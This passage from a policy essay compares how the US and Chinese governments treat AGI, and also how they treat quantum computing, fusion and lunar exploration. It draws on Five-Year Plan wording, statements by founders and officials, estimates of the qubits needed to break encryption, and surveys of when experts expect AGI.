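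AI as a whole ranks very high in the Plan. In chapter 8 it comes first among the frontier fields for strategic programmes, ahead of quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. AI Safety in China counted 30 mentions of it, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* counted more than 50 in the draft, presumably by a different method. Chapter 13, which covers digital and intelligent technology in general, opens with an order to carry out AI+ in full and to 抢占人工智能产业应用制高点, "seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications", which frames the use of AI in industry as a race. The list of "future industries" that Hubei Daily (2026) printed from the adopted text includes embodied AI, quantum technology and fusion, but not general AI.

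MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that China was pledging "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The Chinese wording is narrower. In the chapter on core technologies, the drafters attached 超常规措施 ("extraordinary measures") to a list that begins with integrated circuits and includes machine tools, basic software and biomanufacturing. They used the same adjective about AI only where they told universities to expand AI courses. The measures would still help China's AI companies, because chips are what those companies most lack.

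On compute, officials promised in the Plan only to study whether to build ultra-large AI computing clusters (论证建设超大规模智算集群). The verb 论证 means to examine the case for something. If a translation leaves it out, the phrase could sound like a Chinese answer to the data centres that American companies are building for AGI. In the same section, the drafters asked for lower computing costs for small businesses, and their general rule for infrastructure is to build somewhat ahead of demand but not too far ahead.

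Four months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi came closer to the idea of AGI than any of these documents do. In Guangming Daily's Chinese text, he asked, 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ ("When machines begin to think, how should humanity get along with them?"). ECNS's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) shortened this to a question about "thinking machines", which omits the suggestion that machines are beginning to think.

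Xi's question about machines that think was the first of four, and the others concerned security, ethics and unequal access. am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」* (2026) reported that in the same speech he described AI as a new engine of world economic growth that should empower every industry. The Guangming Daily article, by two scholars in Zhejiang, opens with the line about machines that think, then discusses bringing networks, data and training to developing countries. Xi's question shows that he is willing to talk about such machines in public, but nothing in it suggests that he expects them soon or believes the first country to build them would win anything.

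### What local governments provide

Local governments have used the term more freely than the central government, and they have committed resources to developing the technology. The city of Beijing used it in the title of its May 2023 measures, 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施 ("Several measures to promote the innovative development of general AI in Beijing"). The city promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, create open datasets for training models, fund research on algorithms and set up platforms for testing general AI. Much of this is help in kind, which suits start-ups and university groups that can't afford their own data centres. The city intended the technology for use in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

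Anhui, an inland province with a strong science university, adopted an action plan for general AI (通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划) covering 2023 to 2025. Under this plan, the province and the China Computer Federation held a contest in Wuhu that drew more than 300 project teams. Winners could get financing and publicity, and in some cases subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. Anhui was trying to attract companies, as Chinese provinces often do in fashionable industries. Inner Mongolia, which has many data centres, held a similar contest the same month for more than 120 firms.

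In an April 2025 notice, Shanghai invited teams to take on research challenges in general AI, which it divided into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation sees this as an explicit AGI agenda, and some of the categories go well beyond chatbots. But they are broad enough that a team working on warehouse robots or protein models could apply.

The best example of state support for AGI in the strong sense is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer-vision researcher, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to found it in 2020 with the backing of the city and two national ministries. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a human being. Zhu set up special classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021, and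 in 2023 his institute and Peking University created a national key laboratory for the subject, according to the institute's 2026 brochure. In 2024 the institute unveiled a virtual little girl called Tong Tong, which it describes as the world's first general intelligent agent, and the city government mentioned her in its annual work report.

The Chinese state funds research whose stated aim is AGI, but it also funds a great many other things, and an institute like this one resembles a well-funded academic bet on an unusual method more than a Manhattan Project. The central government has also been trying to restrain local enthusiasm. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reported that in January Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and in the same speech warned provinces against reckless spending, after earlier construction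 had left computing power idle.

The table sets the central texts beside Beijing's measures, the most detailed of the early local policies.

| Document | Date | Phrase | Likely sense | What it commits the state to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 (data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI) | A topic in basic research | Support work on theory |
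| Politburo study session | October 2018 | 勇闯人工智能科技前沿的“无人区” (venture into the "no man's land" of AI's frontier) | Ambitious AI research of any kind | Nothing specific |
| Politburo readout | April 2023 | 重视通用人工智能发展 (attach importance to the development of general AI) | Versatile AI such as chatbots, perhaps AGI as well | Pay attention to it, with no target or budget |
| Beijing's municipal measures | May 2023 | 探索通用人工智能新路径 (explore new paths to general AI) | AGI as a research aim, ordinary AI in most of the text | Provide shared compute, open data and research funds |
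| Politburo study session | April 2025 | 占领先机、赢得优势 (get in first and gain the upper hand) | A lead in AI generally | Develop China's own AI hardware and software |
| AI+ initiative | August 2025 | 智能经济、智能社会 (intelligent economy, intelligent society) | AI in everyday use | Reach adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 (explore development paths for general AI) | Probably AGI, at an unknown distance | Explore, with no date or sum |

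### The founders are much clearer

Chinese company leaders are clearer about what they mean, partly because they tend to use the English abbreviation "AGI". Liang Wenfeng said of DeepSeek, 我们目的地是AGI ("our destination is AGI"). Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, said in a podcast interview that the company's original purpose was to explore "what AGI ultimately is" (探索AGI到底是什么). Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he saw reaching AGI as a moonshot, according to Chan, and he has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years".

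Eddie Wu of Alibaba is the most striking case, because he runs an established company with a lot to spend. He has called achieving AGI a certainty (确定性的事件). In early 2025 he also made a business case for it, saying that AGI would be able to do more than 80% of what people can do and that, since wages make up about half of world GDP, whoever achieved it would create the world's largest industry. Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, and no central document on general AI includes a comparable sum.

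Baidu's Robin Li was more cautious, saying that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. Brookings finds that Chinese companies are less preoccupied with AGI than American ones, and treats Liang and Wu as exceptions. Founders also have reasons to make bold claims, since they need to recruit researchers who could work in California and persuade investors to wait.

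Senior officials know these people. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, while the government was preparing its annual work report, and met Xi within weeks. ChinaTalk's sceptic searched the report for signs of his influence and found a line about the wide application of large models, the phones and computers, and the AI+ initiative, which had already been in the previous year's report. If Liang asked the premier for a national push towards AGI, he didn't get one. But the meetings rule out the possibility that the gap between companies and government exists because Chinese leaders have never come across the idea.

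### What silence can show

A Chinese policy document is mainly an instruction to lower officials, who turn it into plans, budgets and targets, as Chongqing's officials did with AI+. When the central government leaves AGI out, these officials have no AGI targets to meet or budgets to spend. The omission is therefore good evidence that Beijing has not mobilised its ordinary bureaucracy behind AGI.

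The omission of AGI from the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. Xi could privately expect AGI by 2030 and still think that the best preparation is to spread AI through Chinese factories. AI+ is also a plan for using AI, so one wouldn't expect it to discuss AGI. The term appeared in a more authoritative text the following March, which is evidence against reading the omission as a rejection of AGI.

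Chinese officials reuse approved wording wherever they can, so additions to a document are more informative than omissions. AI Safety in China found that many of the Five-Year Plan's phrases on AI were almost identical to those of AI+. Somebody had to propose the clause on general AI and get other offices to agree to it, so it probably deserves more weight than its length suggests, though it falls far short of a programme.

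Public documents also can't rule out a secret one. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate suspects that officials use mild language to avoid frightening the Americans. Chan replies that state institutes, local governments and founders all use the term openly, which would be unlikely if they were trying to hide an interest in it. The Plan is also open about military AI. Janes reports that it makes "intelligentised" warfare a priority for the armed forces. This is good evidence against the idea that Beijing hides its AI ambitions in general, but it does little to show whether a particular secret laboratory exists. The movement of chips and money would be better evidence of that than any text.

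The same caution applies to the United States, since a Chinese analyst who relied on Trump's AI Action Plan might conclude that Washington had little interest in AGI. Outsiders know more about American thinking largely because former officials like Buchanan explain it to journalists, which retired members of the Politburo don't do.

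## What both governments say is at stake in quantum, fusion and space

Official texts support Chan's claim well for quantum technology and less well for fusion and space. Both governments want all three for economic growth and national strength, and both have committed money and talented people to them. They may not agree, however, on what a country would lose by coming second. American officials often raise this, while Chinese officials seldom do and, when asked about space, deny that they are racing.

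### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Much of the information sent over the internet stays secret because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but finding them from their product is very hard. In RSA, a widely used encryption system, anyone may know the product and use it to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. The product is typically 2,048 bits long, or about 617 digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a reasonable time.

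In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the prime factors of a large number by turning the problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can raise 7 to successive powers and keep only the remainder after dividing each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and they repeat every four powers. Half of four is two, and 7 squared is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 each share a prime factor with 15: 48 shares 3, and 50 shares 5.

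The pattern for a 617-digit number is far too long to write out. But a quantum computer's basic units, called qubits, can hold a combination of many values at once, so the machine can do the calculation for a vast range of powers together. Reading the results directly would give only one, at random. Shor's method makes the possibilities interfere with each other, as waves do, so that most of the useless answers cancel out and the reading reveals the length of the pattern.

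Qubits make mistakes constantly, so most of the qubits in a large machine would be used to correct errors. Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated in 2019 that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, running for less than a week, without assuming better hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) reduces the number to 100,000 by using a more compact method of error correction.

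In October 2026, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues published a much lower estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. They calculated that 22,593 qubits could do the job in 3.14 days, or about 611,000 qubits in an hour and a quarter. The 3.14 days allow for about ten runs of nearly eight hours each, because one run would probably not be enough. They also estimated that about 30,000 qubits could break the encryption that protects Bitcoin in an hour.

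Most of these researchers work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds "cat" qubits, and their low estimate depends on how well those qubits resist one of the two main kinds of error. They assumed that each qubit would suffer such an error only about once a century, and they acknowledge that even one error every two months would be far better than anything measured so far. If the errors came about once an hour, the computer would need around 45,000 qubits. The calculation also requires billions of operations without a mistake, whereas a machine without error correction can manage thousands. Nobody is close to building such a computer, but the estimates have fallen so quickly that a government planning for the 2030s can't safely ignore them.

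### The stakes in quantum

Trump signed two orders on quantum technology on 22 June 2026. In the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), he described large quantum computers, "particularly in the hands of adversaries", as a significant threat to common encryption. He also warned that foreign governments can already copy encrypted files and read them later, once they have such a computer. Some files, such as submarine designs, could still be worth reading in fifteen years. The budget office's instructions to agencies, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), add that a large quantum computer could defeat the checks that verify who is on the other end of a connection. The Pentagon announced its own strategy for protecting its command systems in the Department of War's *Securing Global Dominance*.

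The other order is about getting the benefits. In the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), Trump promised economic growth, well-paid jobs and stronger national security, and called for America to secure its place as the world's quantum "superpower". He told officials to pursue a quantum computer large enough to make scientific discoveries and to deliver at least one to an Energy Department site, but set no date. The Pentagon had to choose at least three quantum sensors to put into use by 30 September 2028. Such sensors could help an aircraft navigate when an enemy jams its satellite signals. Trump also asked for an updated national quantum strategy within 180 days, by 19 December 2026.

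Xi had said much the same nearly six years earlier, at a Politburo study session on quantum technology in October 2020. He said that developing the technology faster was very important both for "high-quality development", the Party's phrase for growth based on productivity and technology, and for national security. He also told officials to 抢占量子科技国际竞争制高点, "seize the commanding heights of international competition in quantum technology". In its October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, the Party leadership put quantum first in a list of industries that should become new sources of growth. The final Plan lists quantum second among the frontier fields, after AI.

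Chinese leaders say less in public about breaking codes, but their government is also preparing for it. In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited cryptographers around the world to propose encryption methods that could withstand a quantum computer. China also opened a 2,000-kilometre line between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017 that uses quantum physics to protect encryption keys. The line carries each key on single particles of light, and an eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, alerting the users. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, however, advises against relying on this technique for its most sensitive networks. It prefers post-quantum cryptography, new mathematical methods that run on ordinary equipment.

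They also differ on who should build the computers. In the United States the leading builders are private companies, including IBM, Google and several start-ups. Trump's order asks the Commerce Department to consider "advance market commitments", in which the government promises to buy a product if someone makes it. The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, the law behind the federal research programme, expired in 2023. Nextgov's *Senate committee approves quantum reauthorization bill with 7 amendments* (2026) reported that lawmakers reintroduced a bill to renew it in January 2026 and that a Senate committee approved the bill in April. A House committee approved its own version on 29 April, according to AIP's *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate bill would extend the programme to the end of 2034 and authorise $85 million a year for five years for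 the national standards institute's quantum work, according to a Senate Commerce Committee summary.

In China, universities and state laboratories do most of this work, especially in and around the city of Hefei. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in 2023, Baidu gave up its own soon afterwards, and both handed their equipment to public institutions. Alibaba's chief executive is prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, but the company has evidently decided to leave quantum computing to the state. How much the state spends is uncertain. The often-cited figure of $15 billion is an outside estimate, not a published budget.

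The US-China Commission, the advisory panel that had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, went further than either government. In its November 2025 report, it recommended a national goal of "Quantum First by 2030", aimed at a computing advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. The commissioners argued that whoever led in quantum and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy and gain an edge in intelligence and military targeting that would probably last. This is close to the argument for a decisive advantage in AGI, but it seems too strong for quantum computers alone, since a country that could read its rivals' messages would lose much of the benefit once they changed their encryption. Still, the two governments strongly agree about quantum, and Xi's "commanding heights" and Trump's "superpower" express much the same ambition.

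### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, AI prompted the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to warn about the safety of encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies described the threat as coming "alongside" existing worries about quantum computing, but did not report any advance in quantum hardware.

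They also said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate announcement the same day, the NSA spoke of a "significant threat" and told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that the agency wanted them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately. The two assessments can both be right, though The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) calls them conflicting. A weakness that makes no difference to someone paying by card this week may still matter a great deal to an agency that has to protect its secrets for thirty years.

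The companies' findings are not public. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published theoretical papers with results found using unreleased versions of its Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for attacking lattice problems, the type of mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic said that the algorithm beat earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and had no practical consequences today. A US official said that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

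The NSA does not appear to think that AI has broken RSA altogether. Matishak and Martin note that the agency's guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged and suggested larger RSA keys, of 3,072 bits, as a possible stopgap. Investors were less careful to distinguish AI from quantum computing. Shares in IonQ, which makes quantum computers, rose by more than 15%, The Korea Times reported, although no quantum computer had done anything new. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum".

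The episode complicates Chan's comparison because he treats AI and quantum as separate technologies on which the two governments take different views. A main American fear about quantum computers is that a rival will read the country's secrets, and AI might make that possible before quantum computers do. The agencies also expect these abilities to spread to criminals and America's adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. ("SI" is the White House's new abbreviation for AI.) None of this is evidence of what Beijing thinks, but an official in either government who worries about quantum code-breaking now has the same reason to worry about AI.

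### Fusion

A fusion reactor releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei, usually those of two forms of hydrogen. Because the nuclei repel each other, the fuel in most designs has to be several times hotter than the centre of the Sun. Physicists measure progress by gain, the energy the reaction releases divided by the energy that goes into the fuel.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a government laser laboratory in California, became the first to achieve a gain above one. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a capsule of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. However, the lasers used about 300 megajoules of electricity, roughly a hundred times what the fuel released. By April 2025 the laboratory had reached 8.6 megajoules and a gain of more than four, but the fuel still released less than 3% as much energy as the lasers used in electricity. A power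 station would have to do far better several times a second, and it would lose more than half of the energy when converting heat into electricity.

The American government built the facility mainly to study nuclear weapons without testing them. In January 2025 Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, identified what looked like an even larger laser facility under construction in the Chinese city of Mianyang, which may have a similar purpose. Neither government says much about weapons when it presents fusion as a source of power, so official statements probably understate both governments' military interest.

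For electricity, both countries put more hope in the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines the hot fuel with magnets. BEST, a tokamak under construction in Hefei, is meant to produce more fusion energy than the heating puts into the fuel. Its builders hope to finish it in 2027 and demonstrate some electricity around 2030. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company in Massachusetts, is aiming for a similar gain at about the same time with its own tokamak, SPARC. The company has raised nearly $3 billion, and Google has agreed to buy half the output of the power station it plans to build in Virginia.

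The Energy Department's roadmap of October 2025 relies on companies like this one, and the government has no reactor of its own ready if they fail. The department aimed to help them put commercial fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s, and counted more than $9 billion of private investment so far. It offered to build shared test facilities and to fill gaps in the science, for example by finding materials that can survive inside a reactor. But it said the roadmap did not commit it to any particular level of funding.

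The state owns much more of the fusion industry in China than in the United States. In July 2025 the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation launched China Fusion Energy Company in Shanghai with 15 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) of capital. BEST belongs to a separate effort led by a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Hefei and a company owned largely by local state investors. Jean Paul Allain, who ran the Energy Department's fusion office, estimated in 2024 that China was spending around $1.5 billion a year on fusion, nearly twice the American government's budget. China also has private fusion start-ups, though, and American national laboratories do much of the basic research.

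China's nuclear industry is nevertheless less optimistic about dates. It has talked about a demonstration power plant around 2045 and commercial use around mid-century, ten years or more after the American target. Part of the reason may be that private American companies need dates early enough to satisfy investors, while a Chinese state company can tell the government that the work will take thirty years. The Energy Department adopted a timetable similar to the private companies'.

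The Party's October 2025 proposals for the Five-Year Plan listed fusion and quantum technology as future sources of growth, and China's legislature promised support for fusion research in an atomic energy law that took effect in January 2026. American officials also hope for abundant power and a new industry. Neither government says in these texts that the first country to master fusion would dominate the others. Both countries are partners in ITER, a giant tokamak that seven members, including the European Union, are building in southern France.

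The two governments agree about what fusion is good for, but it is harder to say whether they agree about the rivalry. Some members of Congress and American fusion companies describe a race that the country must not lose, but they are also asking for money. Chinese planners present fusion mainly as an energy source and an industry, and the late dates they set suggest patience.

### Space

The United States and China have set similar target dates for landing people on the Moon. In a December 2025 order, Trump called for Americans to return by 2028 and for the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030. Two months later, NASA reorganised its programme, adding a practice flight in Earth orbit in 2027, but kept the landing in 2028. China's human spaceflight agency has said since 2023 that it will land astronauts by 2030.

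China's plan is simpler. One Long March 10 rocket will launch the crew in a capsule called Mengzhou, and another will launch the lander, Lanyue. The two will meet in orbit around the Moon, where the astronauts will move to the lander for the descent. State-owned companies are building all of it. NASA also plans to send astronauts to a waiting lander, but it has hired two private companies, SpaceX and Blue Origin, to provide one. SpaceX's lander is so large that other spacecraft have to refuel it in Earth orbit before it can leave, which could take ten or more flights. Nobody had shown that this refueling works when Trump set his date. If it does work, NASA will be able to carry far more to the surface than China can at first, which matters more for building an outpost than for a brief visit.

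The difference between private American and state Chinese space efforts is smaller than it looks. NASA's rocket and capsule are traditional government programmes, and China's premier has promoted "commercial space" (商业航天) in his annual reports since 2024. Several private Chinese companies launch satellites.

Both governments see a military side to space. Modern armies depend on satellites for navigation, communication and warning of missile launches. In his order, Trump calls for the ability to detect and counter threats from low orbits out to the Moon, and for prototype missile defences by 2028. In its 2019 defence white paper, China called outer space "a critical domain in international strategic competition", and in 2024 it gave its military space units their own branch, the Aerospace Force. Landing on the Moon adds little military capability, and the case for it has more to do with prestige,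 science and a possible future economy.

Both governments broadly want their country to be the leading space power, or at least one of them. Trump set a target of at least $50 billion in additional investment in American space businesses by 2028. The Chinese leadership aims to make the country a 航天强国, a "strong space power", a phrase that appears alongside manufacturing and transport in its October 2025 proposals for the Five-Year Plan. In a 2022 white paper, China's government called the space industry a critical element of the overall national strategy.

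But the two governments describe the contest very differently. American politicians and NASA administrators have said for years that the country must beat China back to the Moon. Bill Nelson, who led NASA until January 2025, warned that China might land near the lunar south pole, where there is ice, and tell others to keep out. Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople have repeatedly replied that China has no intention of entering a space race. They can point out that China has kept the same target date while the American dates have moved, which is consistent with China following its own timetable.

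The denial deserves only a little weight. A government that expects to do well in a race has little to gain from announcing one, and China's defence white paper openly describes competition in space. The best evidence against the denial comes from Ye Peijian, a leading engineer of China's lunar programme. He compared the Moon to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan also claims and calls the Senkakus, and warned that if others got there first, they would take it over and China would be unable to go. This is almost exactly Nelson's fear with the countries reversed. Ye was not speaking for the government, and the treaty both countries have signed forbids any nation to claim the Moon. But his warning shows that at least one senior person in the Chinese programme believed arriving late could hurt China.

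Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special permission, so there is no lunar equivalent of ITER. China is instead planning a research station with Russia, while the United States has gathered its partners under the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon. It is well documented that both governments think space is important for their security, economies and standing. The idea that both also think they are in a race is partly an American assumption about what China believes. I would therefore call their agreement on space partial, as with fusion, though for a different reason.

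The two governments also agree about AI by such a loose test, since Xi has called it a strategic technology and told officials to move first. The other three technologies differ from AGI in that both governments have concrete goals for them. Both have programmes to build large quantum computers, both support machines meant to produce fusion power, and each has set a year for landing astronauts on the Moon. For AGI, Beijing has published only a clause about exploring paths towards it.

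## The explanation from doubt about how soon AGI will come

Chan's first explanation for Beijing's calm is that a government has little reason to race towards something it doesn't expect for decades. He thinks people in China are still unsure how quickly AI will progress and whether today's methods can lead to AGI. These doubts are separate, so a minister could accept that chatbots are improving very fast and still believe that none will become a general intelligence.

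### The American case for a short wait

The American argument for expecting AGI soon begins with scaling. When developers train a language model with more computing power, more data and more parameters, its errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve. Engineers call these curves scaling laws, and Chan describes a strong belief among American technology leaders that scaling models up far enough will produce AGI. The laws describe only improvements in prediction, and critics of scaling usually dispute the further claim that better prediction eventually amounts to general intelligence.

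METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and works out the length of task that a model completes half the time. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. The best model METR tested in spring 2026 managed at least 16 hours. If the doubling continued at the same pace, that would become 128 hours, or about three weeks' work, by spring 2027 and half a year's work by spring 2028.

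Some of that work would be AI research. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading American AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up researchers' coding, then takes over parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research by itself. One company researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would be most of the way to that final stage.

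Beyond that point the interviewees disagreed, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. The interviews can't show how common either view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improvement, and 25 took part.

American company leaders have attached early dates to this argument. Qian writes that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI might do most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months. She adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI was aiming for AI that could build its own successor in 2028.

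### Bodies, brains and small data

Many leading Chinese scientists think a system has to act in the physical world before it can become generally intelligent. A language model learns mainly from text, which, as Alibaba's Eddie Wu has argued, contains only what people have already expressed. A robot that knocks over a glass may learn something about glasses that nobody has written down.

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, describes the design as a closed loop. The developer first builds a "brain" that can handle language and images, then gives it hands and feet. The machine uses a world model, an internal simulation of how things behave, to predict what an action will do. It then acts and uses the result to correct the model.

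Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered this "embodied" approach in China in the 1980s, expects progress in three stages: language models that interact with people, then software agents that interact with a virtual world, and finally machines that interact with the physical one. American laboratories also work on world models and robots. But Qian finds that Chinese researchers rarely present coding as the answer to everything, and that the feedback loop they envisage is far slower. A program can test a thousand changes to its own code overnight, but a robot's tests take as long as the physical events involved.

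Wuhan is trying something similar across the whole city. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a project that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei announced in 2021 to put AI into the city's industry and research, where it would also learn from the work. A Peking University institute later added a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people. The developers expect AGI to grow out of such experience, but the paper mostly reports numbers of computing centres and client companies, which don't show that any system has become more generally intelligent.

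Other Chinese groups try to copy features of biological nervous systems that ordinary models lack, such as neurons that communicate in brief pulses. Hannas and colleagues trace the link between neuroscience and AI in China to 2014, and say that most Western developers of AGI models disfavour the approach. Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI at the Institute of Automation, acknowledged that data and computing power had brought rapid progress but said AI was still far from AGI, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI* (2025).

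Song-Chun Zhu, whose Beijing institute created the virtual girl Tong Tong, has made one of the fullest Chinese arguments against relying on language models. He told Yuan (2025), in the interview *Song-Chun Zhu*, that it is a misconception to equate general AI with big data, big computing power and large models. He prefers "small data, big tasks", in which a system learns to do many different things from little information, as a child does.

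Zhu's criteria require general AI to handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values instead of passively following its data. A chatbot that waits for a question fails the second criterion, however good its answers are. Zhu made this criticism in January 2025, and it is weaker now that AI agents can work for hours and find many of the intermediate tasks themselves.

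Zhu also made the political argument that an American story about AI had made chips and computing power look like insurmountable barriers, which discouraged investment elsewhere and drew capital to the United States. He concluded that China should stop rushing about in response to foreign ideas. Cai's *‘Giving machines a heart’* reports that a couple of months later Zhu warned of "chaotic investment" in AI and again urged China not to follow Western paths. His view is convenient for a country short of chips and for a scientist whose institute competes with large-model companies for money, though faith in scaling is just as convenient for the American companies that own the most chips.

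Most Chinese companies do not pursue these alternatives. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, said on *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the mainstream commercial approach in China is to scale large models and follow Western developments closely. However, the Politburo has heard from someone who favours an alternative. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed it in April 2025, believes that processing data is not enough for AGI, according to Qian. In his view, a machine must also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to what happens. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo when to expect such machines.

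### Lu Chuanying's two paths

Lu Chuanying, a fellow at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, argued in June 2026 that uncertainty about AGI can also justify a policy (Lu, 2026, *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the American approach, which he calls "model-centric", a few large companies concentrate resources on improving the best models, with AGI as the ultimate goal. China follows what he calls a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state builds computing networks, opens up places to use AI and leaves room for several technical routes. It treats AGI as a capability to build into the country's development.

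Lu reasons that nobody knows which technical route leads to AGI, when it will arrive or what it will do to society. A country that commits to one route may get there sooner, but it will struggle to change course if that route reaches a limit. He concedes that China's path requires more coordination and makes the timing of breakthroughs unpredictable, and he doesn't consider either path superior.

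Doubt about when AGI will come is a more persuasive explanation than the idea that Chinese leaders don't believe in it. Leaders need only think that they can't predict the date and that a bet on one method would be hard to reverse, even if they don't think AGI is forty years away.

The article is less reliable as a description of the two governments. Lu writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but three months earlier the Five-Year Plan had called for exploring paths to 通用人工智能. Presumably he reads the Chinese term in its modest sense. He also says that the United States began systematically preparing for AGI in 2016, under Obama, but American policy has never been that single-minded.

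He was also writing partly for foreigners. A Tsinghua University centre reprinted the article in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The centre has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with Brookings since 2019. The collection came out just after the two presidents agreed to start official talks on AI, which was a good time to present both countries' choices as rational.

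### What Chinese experts say about dates

Chinese company leaders seldom say when they expect AGI. Chan contrasts them with Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The closest Chinese equivalent he mentions is a senior DeepSeek researcher's warning in 2025 that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years. Tse also hears much less from companies and policymakers in China about AGI timelines or a finish line.

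eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that speakers at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. They were predicting who would be ahead, not when AGI would arrive, so their forecast could be right even if an American company built AGI the following year.

A Chinese founder who avoids giving a date for AGI may still expect it soon, perhaps by 2029. He might see no benefit in saying so when his government wants useful products and Washington is looking for reasons to restrict chips.

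The available surveys don't settle whether Chinese researchers expect AGI later than Western ones. Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 valid responses in China for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* between May and July 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT. They posted the questionnaire online and shared it on WeChat, so the respondents selected themselves, and only 29% were AI scholars or developers. The question was "When do you expect Strong AI to be developed?", where "strong AI" covered both AGI and superintelligence. The most common answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

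Zeng and Sun also asked 63 people with honours from Chinese scientific bodies which animal's level AI could reach by 2030. About 5% said human level, and a fifth said the level of a fruit fly at most.

They concluded that Chinese expectations were somewhat later than foreign ones. About 89% of their respondents chose some date up to and including "after 2120", while in a 2018 survey they cite from outside China, 90% of AI scholars put the date at around 2109. But "after 2120" has no upper limit, so the 89% includes everyone who gave any date and can't be compared with a particular year.

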